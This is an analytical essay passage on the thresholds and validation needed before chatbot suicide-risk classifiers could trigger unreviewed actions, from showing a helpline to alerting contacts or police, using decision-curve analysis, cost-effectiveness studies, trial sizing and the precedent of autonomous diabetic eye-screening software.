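B must account for how often the action works. Suppose preventing the outcome is worth V, the action prevents it in a share e of true cases, and the action does harm H to everyone it reaches, including true cases. B is then e × V − H, and the threshold becomes H / (e × V). If the action works half as often, the threshold doubles. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only people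 with a heart attack risk of at least 10% should take it. If the drug lowers the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

If e × V is smaller than H, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify acting. The online skills training that Simon and colleagues tested may be an example, since patients offered it had a higher rate of self-harm (hazard ratio 1.29).

Suppose that giving someone a helpline number they don't need does one ten-thousandth as much harm as giving it to someone who needs it does good. The risk threshold for giving the number is then 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%. If a needless police visit does one-fiftieth as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 1 / 51, or about 2%. Both ratios are value judgements, and someone who would accept a thousand needless visits for each needed one would set the threshold for a visit at about 0.1%.

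The ratio for police visits also depends on an unstated assumption about how well they work. If a visit prevents one in ten deaths, a ratio of 1 to 50 means that preventing a death is worth about 510 needless visits. If it prevents one in a hundred, the figure is about 5,100.

Vickers and colleagues describe the threshold as a choice a doctor makes for each patient, often after talking with them, because people differ in how much they fear the disease and the intervention. Software with a single cut-off applies one company's judgement to everyone, including people for whom a police visit would be unusually dangerous.

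### Net benefit and the choice of target

Net benefit uses the same ratio to score a whole policy:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × H / B) / people assessed

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to net profit, with H / B as the exchange rate between false and true positives. Never intervening has a net benefit of zero.

In the earlier example of one million weekly users, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 11,410 people. Suppose the company sends police to all of them without review, at a ratio of 1 to 50. The table is based on the generous assumption that three of the flagged users would otherwise die by suicide within the week. The 0.06% rate used earlier implies fewer than one.

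| What counts as a case | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed planning or intent | 1,425 | 9,985 | about 1,225 |
| Death by suicide within a week | 3 | 11,407 | about −225 |

Both rows describe the same flags and visits. The first row counts a police visit as a full success whenever it reaches someone who has written about planning suicide. But the visit is meant to stop an imminent death, and only the second row measures that. Expressed planning is a suitable target for a helpline, which is meant for anyone thinking about suicide. Obegi (2023), in *Distinguishing Prevention from Treatment in Suicide Prevention*, criticises other researchers for similarly confusing suicide with suicidality, and preventing suicide with treating suicidality.

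Police visits may also prevent nonfatal attempts. Even if an attempt counted as much as a death, the policy would break even only if about 224 of the flagged users would attempt suicide within the week, which is 16% of those who had really written about planning. By comparison, about 14% of the emergency-department patients described earlier attempted suicide within a month.

Using expressed planning as the target, which is the wrong one, also makes human review look wasteful. With the accuracy assumed earlier, review leaves 1,140 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. That gives a net benefit of 1,120 on this target, so the company would seem to do better by sending police without review. When the target is death within a week, review raises the net benefit from −225 to about −40 if reviewers keep 80% of the true cases, which is still worse than sending nobody.

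A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with acting on everyone and acting on nobody. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it does best at every threshold that reasonable people might choose. For the helpline, the ratio of the harm of showing the number needlessly to the benefit of showing it to someone who needs it is 1 to 10,000. At that ratio, the classifier's net benefit is about 1,424 per million, compared with about 1,400 for showing the number to every user. If the ratio were below about 1 to 13,000, the company should show the number to everyone and skip the classifier.

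*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* includes a decision curve for a model that predicted self-harm or suicide within 30 days among people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. At risk thresholds up to 0.06%, the model did about as well as screening everyone, and above that it did better. Its net benefit was close to zero at a threshold of 10%, so it could help to decide whom to screen but was of almost no use in deciding whether to intervene drastically.

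Such analyses are still uncommon. Miché, Strippoli and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model* that no earlier study had focused mainly on whether predictions of long-term suicide attempt risk are useful in practice.

Monitoring also has downsides for people it never flags, such as lost privacy. To account for these, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. Someone who would let software scan 10,000 users to find one who is planning suicide would subtract 100 per million from the helpline's net benefit of 1,424 per million. Someone who would stop at 700 users would subtract about 1,430 per million, which cancels the benefit.

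### How accurate a model must be to pay for outreach or therapy

Health economists set thresholds in much the same way, but count costs in money. The required PPVs for US primary care mentioned earlier come from *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021). The researchers simulated offering patients above a risk cut-off either follow-up contact, such as a safety plan and telephone calls, or cognitive behavioural therapy. They counted a policy as cost-effective if each extra year of life in full health cost the health system no more than $150,000.

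| | Follow-up contact | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Assumed share of patients who accept | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% (95% CI 7% to 37%) | 36% (95% CI 23% to 60%) |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

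Their results fit the formula above. When they halved the assumed effect of follow-up contact, the required PPV for attempts doubled to 1.6%. When they halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, the required PPV barely changed, because it depends on the action being considered.

Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity, so all three passed the test for follow-up contact and one passed it for therapy. The required PPVs are also normal for preventive medicine. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler and colleagues make the same argument about statins, which doctors prescribe to people with mildly raised cholesterol at a yearly PPV of 0.75%. Preventing one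 case of disease takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment.

But Ross and colleagues took the treatment effects from studies of people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. They had no evidence that the same help works for patients identified by a model, so they supported pilot studies but thought large-scale use premature. The trial by Simon and colleagues, published a year later, weakens the case for follow-up contact. Only 31% of patients offered care management actively engaged with it. The hazard ratio for self-harm was 1.07, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.37, which just excludes the assumed 17% reduction. The comparison is rough because the programmes and outcomes differed, but even a perfect PPV would not justify outreach that has no effect.

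The analysis also leaves out most of what H stands for. Ross and colleagues found no data on whether such programmes stigmatise primary care patients, so they did not count side effects or side benefits. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may not matter if a high-risk label does no harm and the help has other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths. Their argument is plausible for a telephone call that the patient can decline, but not for a police visit.

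In the simulation, a clinician first evaluates every flagged patient. A PPV of 0.8% is therefore enough to start a human assessment, but the analysis does not show that an autonomous system could act without one.

A risk model can also pay for itself by sparing people treatment. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, the economic model mentioned earlier, estimates that the tool saves about £300 per patient assessed. It correctly identified low-risk patients, so fewer people faced the harms of preventive treatment.

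### Reasons to act that do not rest on prediction

Severity-based assessment describes a patient's current suicidal thoughts, intent and planning. Teismann and colleagues compare it to the assessment of chest pain, where a doctor does not need to estimate the chance of death before responding. The approach relies on a version of the precautionary principle, under which a clinician should act when a serious harm is plausible but nobody can quantify it, and should provide more care when the danger is greater, because doing nothing is unacceptable when a life is at stake.

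Severity is a suitable criterion for chat monitoring because the evidence for it is in the text. But just as chest pain justifies an immediate examination rather than immediate surgery, severe suicidality in a chat justifies a direct question and an offer of help. Police visits can cause serious harm that nobody has properly quantified, so precaution is another reason to avoid them. Teismann and colleagues accept that most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near term, and that compulsory admission based on severity alone raises ethical problems similar to those of admission based on predicted risk.

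Another approach allows coercion only if the person cannot make their own decisions. Clinicians assess this capacity by asking whether the patient understands the relevant information, sees how it applies to them, can weigh the options and express a consistent choice. If the patient meets these criteria, clinicians should respect the choice even if it carries risk. Teismann and colleagues note that capacity is hard to judge in suicidal people because hopelessness and extreme psychological pain may impair it. They add that there is evidence of some impairment in quite a few suicidal people.

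Decision-making capacity works better as a limit on what software may do than as grounds for it to act. A chatbot could ask the right questions, but it would have to tell despair from an inability to reason, often without knowing the user's age or whether they are drunk. None of the classifier tests described earlier measured whether software can do this. Whoever wants to override a person's choice also bears the burden of proof, and an unreviewed score does little to meet it.

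The case for autonomous action is stronger when the user has consented in advance. Someone who is well can decide whom they would want to hear about a crisis, and can judge H and B for themselves. One person may want a sister to know at the slightest sign of trouble, while another would find any alert unbearable. But consent means little if the company does not disclose the error rate. If specificity is 99% per week and errors are independent, a user who never writes about planning suicide has about a 40% chance of at least one false alert in a year. At 99.9%, the chance is 5%.

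A needs-based approach involves asking what led to the crisis and what would make the person feel safer, and it requires no prediction. Teismann and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced suicide attempts when it included the patient's own account of the crisis, but not otherwise. They acknowledge that the approach gives no clear rule for when to intervene. *Pokorny's complaint* avoids that problem by recommending that mental health services try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. A chatbot company could similarly respond well to all distress, whatever the person's risk score. Need is a good reason to offer help but a poor reason to tell a third party against the person's wishes, because most people who need help do not need this kind of intervention.

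### From a helpline to a police visit

Showing a helpline (level 1) easily meets the threshold for acting without review. In the classifier tests described earlier, the PPV for expressed planning at ChatGPT's base rate was between 1% and 31%, well above the threshold of 0.01%. Even if showing the number needlessly did twenty times as much harm as assumed, the threshold would be only 0.2%. The best objection is that if a chatbot answers every dark joke with a crisis line, people may learn to ignore the number or stop confiding. That is a reason to word the reply carefully and reduce false flags, but human review would delay the number for people who need it now. Unsolicited therapy exercises are riskier. Patients in the trial by Simon and colleagues could ignore the skills training, and self-harm still rose among those offered it. A company should therefore test such a programme in a trial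 before its chatbot offers it automatically.

At level 2, software can act at once to stop a role-play that encourages suicide, and the company can undo a mistake in minutes. But a user who has finally told someone about suicidal thoughts may feel punished if the chatbot's manner suddenly changes or the conversation ends. No study has measured how often that happens. The risk is much smaller if the chatbot explains the change and keeps talking. Software should not lock someone out of their account by itself, because that can remove the only place where they were asking for help.

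Notifying a contact the user chose (level 3) is the hardest case. The user has consented, the contact knows them and can call, and without review, no stranger reads the chat. Expressed planning is also a reasonable target, since the contact's job is to check in. At a ratio of 1 to 50, a PPV of 12.5% would be more than enough. But nobody has shown that these alerts help, so B is a guess. A frightened contact may call the police, which turns a level 3 error into a level 5 one. The contact may also be a former partner whom the user forgot to remove. Human review should therefore remain the default, with an exception for adults who have explicitly chosen unreviewed alerts after seeing the false-alarm rate. Those users should get a warning and a short time to cancel before an alert is sent. They should be able to cancel even though some people in real danger will do so, because an alert they cannot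 stop would no longer rest on their consent.

The case for level 4 is strongest for children. Parents are responsible for their safety, and a system that alerts only a contact the teenager has chosen will miss those who choose nobody. Some parents in the survey described earlier first learned of a possible risk from an alert. But the harm of a false or clumsy alert depends on the teenager's home, which the software cannot observe. If the parents are abusive, or hostile to the teenager's sexuality, H could be many times the average, and the abuse or hostility may also be why the teenager is suicidal. A reviewer can at least look for signs of this in the conversation and ask the teenager. Adults who have chosen no contact have not consented to an alert, and no parent is responsible for them, so the argument for acting without review is weaker for them than for children.

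Level 5 misses a 2% threshold by a factor of about 75, because three deaths among 11,410 flagged users is a PPV of 0.03%. Even a perfect classifier of expressed planning would reach only 0.06%. Kessler and colleagues studied veterans leaving psychiatric hospital, a group at much higher risk. Of the highest-scoring 5%, only 1.2% died by suicide within a year and 0.12% within a week.

Supporters of police visits can argue that the ratio should be far more lopsided than 1 to 50, because a death is irreversible and a frightening evening is not. To justify the visits in the example, it would have to be at least 1 to 3,800. If visits prevented one in ten of the deaths they were meant to prevent, police would make about 38,000 visits for each life saved. At the rate assumed earlier, one death or serious injury in 10,000 visits, officers would kill or seriously injure about four people for each life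 saved. Both rates are hypothetical, but anyone who wants to automate these visits needs real estimates of both.

### An imminent threat with no reviewer available

Suppose a user writes that a suicide attempt has begun or is about to begin, and nobody at the company is on duty. The low PPVs above do not settle this case, because they cover everyone who expresses planning or intent, and someone already making an attempt is at far higher risk.

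Ross and colleagues assume that 8.8% of suicide attempts are fatal, based on hospital and emergency department data. The CDC's figures, which include attempts that never reach a hospital, imply about 3%. For the risk of death to exceed the 2% threshold, the probability that the user's statement is true would have to be at least 22% at the higher fatality rate, or 63% at the lower one. A reader of such a message might well think it that likely to be true.

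Those levels would be harder for software to reach across millions of users. Suppose that 15 in a million users make a true statement of this kind in a given week and that the classifier finds them all. To reach those levels, it could raise only about 50 false flags per million users at the higher fatality rate, or about nine at the lower one. That requires a specificity of at least 99.995%. No classifier described earlier came close while still finding most crises, although none was tested only on imminent statements, which may be easier to recognise. Fiction, jokes and people testing the chatbot would all cause errors. If a message alone could trigger a police visit, anyone with access to another person's account could send officers to that person's home.

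For a large company, whether a reviewer is available is mostly a staffing decision. With 800 million weekly users, a rate of 15 per million would mean 12,000 true statements a week. If there were ten false flags for each true one, reviewers would have 132,000 cases a week. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 275 people. A small service may not be able to staff nights, but it can arrange in advance for a crisis line to take over. A counsellor there can talk to the user and judge the case, so the service does not have to choose between an automated police call and no human help.

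Until a person is available, the chatbot can act without review to ask directly whether the user is in danger now, give the emergency number, offer to connect a call, keep the conversation going and alert any contact the user has approved for unreviewed alerts. The user's answers also provide new evidence, since someone who was writing a story will usually say so.

An automatic call to emergency services is defensible in the remaining case, where the user has confirmed the danger when asked directly and then stopped replying, and no reviewer, crisis counsellor or approved contact can be reached. The evidence is then much stronger than a single flag, and the user could die during a delay. An ambulance is preferable to police where the local service allows it. The message should state that no person has read the conversation, so that the dispatcher does not mistake a classifier's output for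 a witness's report.

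## How should a threshold for acting without review be validated?

Outside the conversation, the strongest candidate for action without review is an alert to a contact whom an adult user has named, provided the user has agreed that nobody will read the chat first. To offer such alerts, a chatbot company needs a classifier, a cut-off and an estimate of how much harm a needless alert does. Any of these could be wrong, and the alert might not help, so the company has to test all four, starting with tests in which a mistake would affect nobody.

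No regulator appears to prescribe a sequence for this. The one below adapts the usual path for medical AI.

| Stage | Rough minimum size | What would fail the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the protocol | None | The target, window, action or harm ratio is missing, or someone changes it after seeing results |
| 2. Test on new people at the real base rate | 865 flagged people | The lower confidence limit of the PPV is below the threshold probability |
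| 3. Run silently on live chats | Another 865, spread over months | The PPV falls below the threshold in live use or in a large subgroup |
| 4. Compare with human reviewers | 970 cases | Reviewers would have stopped many false alerts, and the time saved does not make up for them |
| 5. Randomise the action | 2,600 to 117,000 people per arm, depending on the outcome | The alert has no benefit, or self-harm rises |
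| 6. Release in steps | 1,000 alerts in the first step | The results meet a stopping rule |

### Fixing the question in advance

In this example, the target could be suicidal planning or intent that users express as their own on the day they write the message. The action is a text to the contact, sent ten minutes after a warning unless the user cancels it. The harm ratio is 1 to 9, which puts the threshold probability at 10%. Users and contacts should help set that ratio because the errors harm them.

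Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed suicide prediction models and validations. In 41%, they could not tell when the model was meant to be used, and 10% had no clear prediction window. A company that leaves these points open can nearly always find some use for which its results look good enough.

The protocol should also name the software version and list the changes that send the system back to stage 2. These should include a new classifier or cut-off, and also a new chat model, because it changes what users write.

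### Testing the flag at the real base rate

The company next tests the flag on people whose data it did not use to build the classifier, such as users in another country or in later months. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for judging whether to trust the accuracy figures from such a test. Several of its 18 questions about evaluation address common faults in suicide research: whether the share of cases in the data matches the real share, whether the people who determined the outcome could see the predictors, and whether each predictor would have been available when the model had to run. Others cover sample size, calibration and net benefit.

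The *PROBAST+AI* checklist rates applicability separately from bias. Even a flawless test on veterans' hospital records would be weak evidence of how well a model works on students' chats. Social media studies are the research closest to chat monitoring, and *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied the checklist to seven of them. It rated none at low risk of bias overall and only one as low concern for applicability.

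The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a separate guideline on how researchers should report prediction models. Nobody can judge a study without good reporting, although good reporting does not make a study sound. Of the 53 machine-learning studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, nine followed an earlier version of this guideline or a similar one, and only 11 explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size.

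For a PPV, the calculation is simple:

flagged people needed = 1.96² × PPV × (1 − PPV) / margin²

Estimating a PPV of 10% to within 2 percentage points requires about 865 flagged people with known outcomes. Estimating a PPV of 0.3% to within 0.1 points requires about 11,500. In the earlier example, the PPV for death within a week of a flagged chat was about 0.03%. Estimating that to within 0.01 points requires about 115,000 people.

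The system should pass only if the whole confidence interval for its PPV lies above the threshold. If the PPV is 12.5% among 865 flagged users, the lower limit is 10.3% and the system narrowly passes. If the PPV is the same among 400 flagged users, the lower limit is 9.3% and the system fails until the company has more data.

These numbers refer to people, because ten flags from one user provide less information than ten flags from ten users. But for 24 of the 49 suicide models and validations with clustered data, the sample size was reported only in visits or similar units. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also judged that 77% of all the models and validations had too few people or outcomes. One external validation had only 18 outcomes.

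Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires finding true cases, including those the software missed. Estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within 2 points takes about 460 true cases. If 0.15% of users express planning or intent in a week, a random sample would need about 300,000 users to include that many. It is more practical to read a larger share of the unflagged chats with high scores and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to represent all users.

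### A silent run, with reviewers on the same cases

During a silent run, the software reads live conversations and records the alerts it would have sent. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) calls this shadow mode and distinguishes it from live evaluation, in which decisions affect people's care. Only the new alerts should be silent. The chatbot must still show helplines, and reviewers must still handle any alerts the company already uses. Because this help may prevent some attempts, a silent run can underestimate how many flagged people would have attempted suicide without it.

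With a million weekly users, the classifier from the earlier example would flag 865 people in about half a day. The company should still keep collecting flagged cases for several months, because the classifier's errors may be different at night, during school holidays or after an update to the chat model, and a sample from one afternoon would miss all of these.

The company can have its reviewers decide the same flagged cases as the software, then compare both sets of decisions with those of an expert panel that has seen neither. Using the reviewers as the standard would count every disagreement as the software's mistake. If the software and the reviewers disagree on 20% of cases, and one of them is right in 60% of those disagreements, the company would need about 970 cases to detect the difference in accuracy with 80% power.

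An AI system and the clinicians it is compared with should judge the same cases. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. They compared its sensitivity of 87% with sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists in three earlier studies. Those ophthalmologists examined other patients, so differences in disease severity may explain some of the gap.

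The company should also record how long each review took and ask the panel in how many true cases the delay could have mattered, since the main potential advantage of unreviewed alerts is speed.

### Finding out what happened to chatbot users

A hospital can look up whether a patient returned after a suicide attempt, but a chatbot company may not know a user's real name. The company has three main ways to learn users' outcomes, each with its own bias.

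A blinded expert panel is the quickest way to validate the threshold. Two or more clinicians read a mixture of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which is which. Each transcript should end at the message being judged, because a crisis reply from the chatbot would reveal the flag. The panel's judgement is enough to estimate the PPV in this example, but not to support claims about later attempts. Because the panel reads the same text as the classifier, both will miss a plan that the user hides, and the test will count the case as a correct decision not to flag.

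To track deaths and hospital-treated attempts, the company can ask users for permission to match their details with official records. It should ask when they sign up for alerts, because mostly the calmer users would answer a request sent after a flag. Users who agree may still differ from those who refuse, perhaps by trusting the company more. Hospital records also omit untreated attempts, and officials sometimes record suicides as accidents. Both problems make flags look less accurate than they are.

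Follow-up messages can find untreated attempts, but the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to reply. Suppose 200 of 10,000 flagged users attempt suicide within a month. If 30% of those 200 reply and half of the other users do, the replies will show 60 attempts among 4,960 people, a rate of 1.2% instead of 2%. People who have died cannot reply. A message asking how someone is doing may also affect them, so a trial has to send it to every arm.

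Abràmoff and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes by assuming that the software had been wrong about all 40 participants who had no expert grading. Sensitivity fell from 87% to 81%, which was still good enough. The same approach would be useless for the survey above, where the true rate of attempts could be anywhere from 0.6% to 51%. A company that wants to make claims about attempts therefore needs linked records for most participants, with follow-up messages as a supplement.

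### Randomising the action

A small live pilot should come before a full trial. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers this stage with 27 items that emphasise safety and how people use the system. It fits an autonomous alert only partly, because it applies to AI that supports human judgement rather than replacing it. Vasey and colleagues treat the clinicians who use a system as study participants, alongside patients. A trial of alerts should likewise include the contacts who receive them as participants, because much depends on whether they telephone, panic or call the police.

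The full trial then tests whether alerts help. The table gives the number of people needed in each of two arms for 80% power at a 5% significance level.

| Outcome without the alert | Reduction to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, 0.3% | 20% | 117,000 |
| Suicide, 0.3% | 10% | 496,000 |
| Suicide attempt, 3% | 20% | 11,500 |
| Suicide attempt, 12% | 20% | 2,600 |

The second row also applies if only half of contacts respond to alerts and the alerts prevent 20% of suicides among the users whose contacts do. A large chatbot company could find 234,000 flagged users within days, but it would have far more trouble finding that many who had named a contact, agreed to take part and allowed access to their records.

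Testing whether alerts work better without review would be even harder. Suppose a reviewed alert prevents 20% of suicides and an immediate one prevents 25%. A trial would need about 1.6 million people per arm to detect that difference. No company is likely to run one, so the case for removing the reviewer will have to rest on errors, delays and outcomes less severe than suicide.

A study could measure suicide attempts instead of deaths, but a result for one may not hold for the other. Evaluations of the US veterans' programme REACH VET found fewer documented attempts but no detectable effect on deaths. Alerts could also raise the number of recorded attempts, because the contacts alerted may take people to hospital who would otherwise have gone untreated. Interviewers who do not know which group each person was in could reduce this bias by asking everyone about attempts.

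Trials that measure earlier steps, such as whether the contact got in touch or the user saw a clinician, can be much smaller. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomised 275 patients whom software had flagged for possible retinopathy. Of those who got the result at once, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The trial did not show that anyone kept their sight, but attendance is a reasonable substitute because treatment for retinopathy works. There is no comparable evidence that a call from a worried friend prevents suicide.

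Several organisations could pool smaller trials. Twenty trials with about 11,700 people each would reach the total needed to detect a 20% fall in suicide, provided the alerts had similar effects everywhere. Similar effects are doubtful if one trial tests texts to a spouse and another tests calls to a parent. Pooling also requires good records of what each trial tested. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, known as CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items to the standard rules for reporting randomised trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against it. The median trial reported 90% of the items, but many left out the algorithm's version. Chatbots change often, so without the version it could be impossible to tell whether two trials tested the same product. Companies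 should therefore agree on the action, outcomes and version records before the trials start.

The trial result also affects the threshold. If alerts are half as effective as the company assumed, the minimum PPV rises from 10% to 20%, and a classifier with a PPV of 12.5% no longer meets it.

A randomised trial can't ethically test whether automatic emergency calls save lives, because it would withhold help from some users who have confirmed an immediate danger and stopped replying. The company can still rehearse these calls with dispatchers and investigate every real one.

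### Releasing in steps

If the alerts pass the trial, the company can release them to a small group and expand only after checking the results. It has to set a stopping rule in advance that defines which result ends or pauses the release. For example, the expert panel could review the first 1,000 alerts, and the company could pause the release if fewer than 100 were true. A system with a PPV of 12.5% would trigger this rule by chance less than 1% of the time, while one whose PPV had fallen to 8% would nearly always trigger it.

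Rare harms need a different rule, because even if 1,000 alerts cause no death or serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 330. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 alerts without such an event. During the early steps, the release should be paused after one death or serious injury that an alert may have caused, or after one message to a contact the user had already removed, since that would mean the consent system had failed.

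An independent safety board should have the authority to stop, because managers who have promised the feature to users may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### The precedent of diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR, the software that Abràmoff and colleagues tested, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. Its maker funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and discussed the pass marks with the FDA beforehand. An outside firm locked the software and withheld the results from the company until the end. Expert graders who did not know the software's results determined who had diabetic retinopathy.

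Even this trial left it uncertain whether sensitivity met the 85% target. The estimate was 87%, but the confidence interval extended down to 82%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

Later studies tested similar products. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated AEYE-DS in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Most of them are from the company that makes it. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested DAIRET for sorting patients in ordinary clinics. The table compares IDx-DR, AEYE-DS and DAIRET with the pooled suicide models. The likelihood ratios, and the PPVs for IDx-DR and DAIRET, were calculated from the reported results.

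| System | Target | Base rate | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | More than mild retinopathy | 24% | 8 | 73% |
| AEYE-DS, main study | More than mild retinopathy | 12% | 11 | 60% |
| DAIRET | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 2.4% | 4 | 9% |
| Pooled machine-learning models | Suicide, various windows | 0.7% | 10 | 6% |

A flag from the authorised eye software raises the odds of disease by about as much as a flag from the suicide models raises the odds of suicide. The eye software has a much higher PPV mainly because retinopathy is common among people with diabetes. It also misses far fewer cases, with a sensitivity of around 90% compared with 45% for the suicide models. The DAIRET study found all 25 patients with moderate or worse disease, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

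DAIRET's PPV of 9% is tolerable because the next step is an eye examination. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" eye software decides who needs a specialist and does not make the final diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues write that false positives do not lead to unnecessary treatment because an eye-care provider sees every referred patient. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to connect a flagged user to a counsellor, who can correct a mistake before it affects anyone else. If the chatbot told the user's mother instead, there would be no such chance to correct it.

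Retinopathy screening also differs from suicide prediction because the disease is already visible in the photograph, so graders can check the answer without waiting to see who goes blind. Doctors also know how the disease develops and how to treat it. Public health bodies expect these things, among others, of a screening programme. Spittal and colleagues compared suicide prediction algorithms with 12 screening criteria and found that the algorithms met only one, an adequate understanding of how common the problem is and whom it affects. They partly met a second, an agreed course of action after a positive result.

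Saying that automatic alerts even partly meet that second criterion seems generous, since there is no agreement on who should be told about a flagged chat. A company that completed all six stages could meet several other criteria, such as a defined target population, adequate accuracy and benefits that outweigh the harms. It could not meet all of them by itself, because one requires timely access to every part of the programme, which depends on whether local services have enough counsellors and clinicians to see the people an alert identifies.

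The US rules for software that reads eye photographs would still be a good model for regulators, because the requirements described here don't depend on the use of photographs. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, classes the software as a prescription device subject to special controls, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The maker must test the software under realistic conditions and report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. It must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. It also needs a protocol for deciding which changes could affect safety, and must summarise the test results in the product's labelling.

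### What companies should publish

Outsiders can do some of this validation. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers, it set a pass mark of 95% for the five most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them. But such tests can measure only missed cases. Testers also may not know whether a result changed because of a new safety feature or a new model, which Common Sense Media lists as a limitation of its study.

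A company that sends alerts should therefore publish these figures at least every quarter, for each version of its software:

1. **Flags.** The number of people monitored and the number flagged.
2. **Actions.** The number of interventions at each level, and how many a person reviewed first.
3. **Confirmed false alerts.** These should appear next to the number of confirmed true alerts and the number with an unknown outcome.
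4. **Known misses.** Cases that the company learned about later from families, complaints or linked records, with an estimate from a sample of unflagged chats.
5. **Delays.** The median time from message to alert, and the time within which 95% of alerts arrived.
6. **Subgroup results.** Error rates by age, sex, language and, where users have agreed to provide it, ethnicity, with the number of cases behind each figure.
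7. **Serious harms.** Deaths, injuries, arrests and involuntary examinations that followed an alert.

The unknown outcomes in the third item are essential. Suppose a company sends 1,000 alerts and confirms that 50 were true and 100 were false. It could advertise that only 10% of its alerts were false, but the other 850 outcomes are unknown, so the PPV could be anywhere from 5% to 90%.

Error rates reveal little about which words trigger a flag, so publishing them is unlikely to help users evade detection, as companies may object. Companies may also object that publication would expose individuals in small groups. This concern is reasonable, and they can address it by combining data from several quarters or by giving very small counts only to a regulator.

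Most users will never read a quarterly report, so the false-alert rate should also appear on the settings page where an adult agrees to unreviewed alerts. The page should express the rate as that person's chance of at least one false alert within a year.
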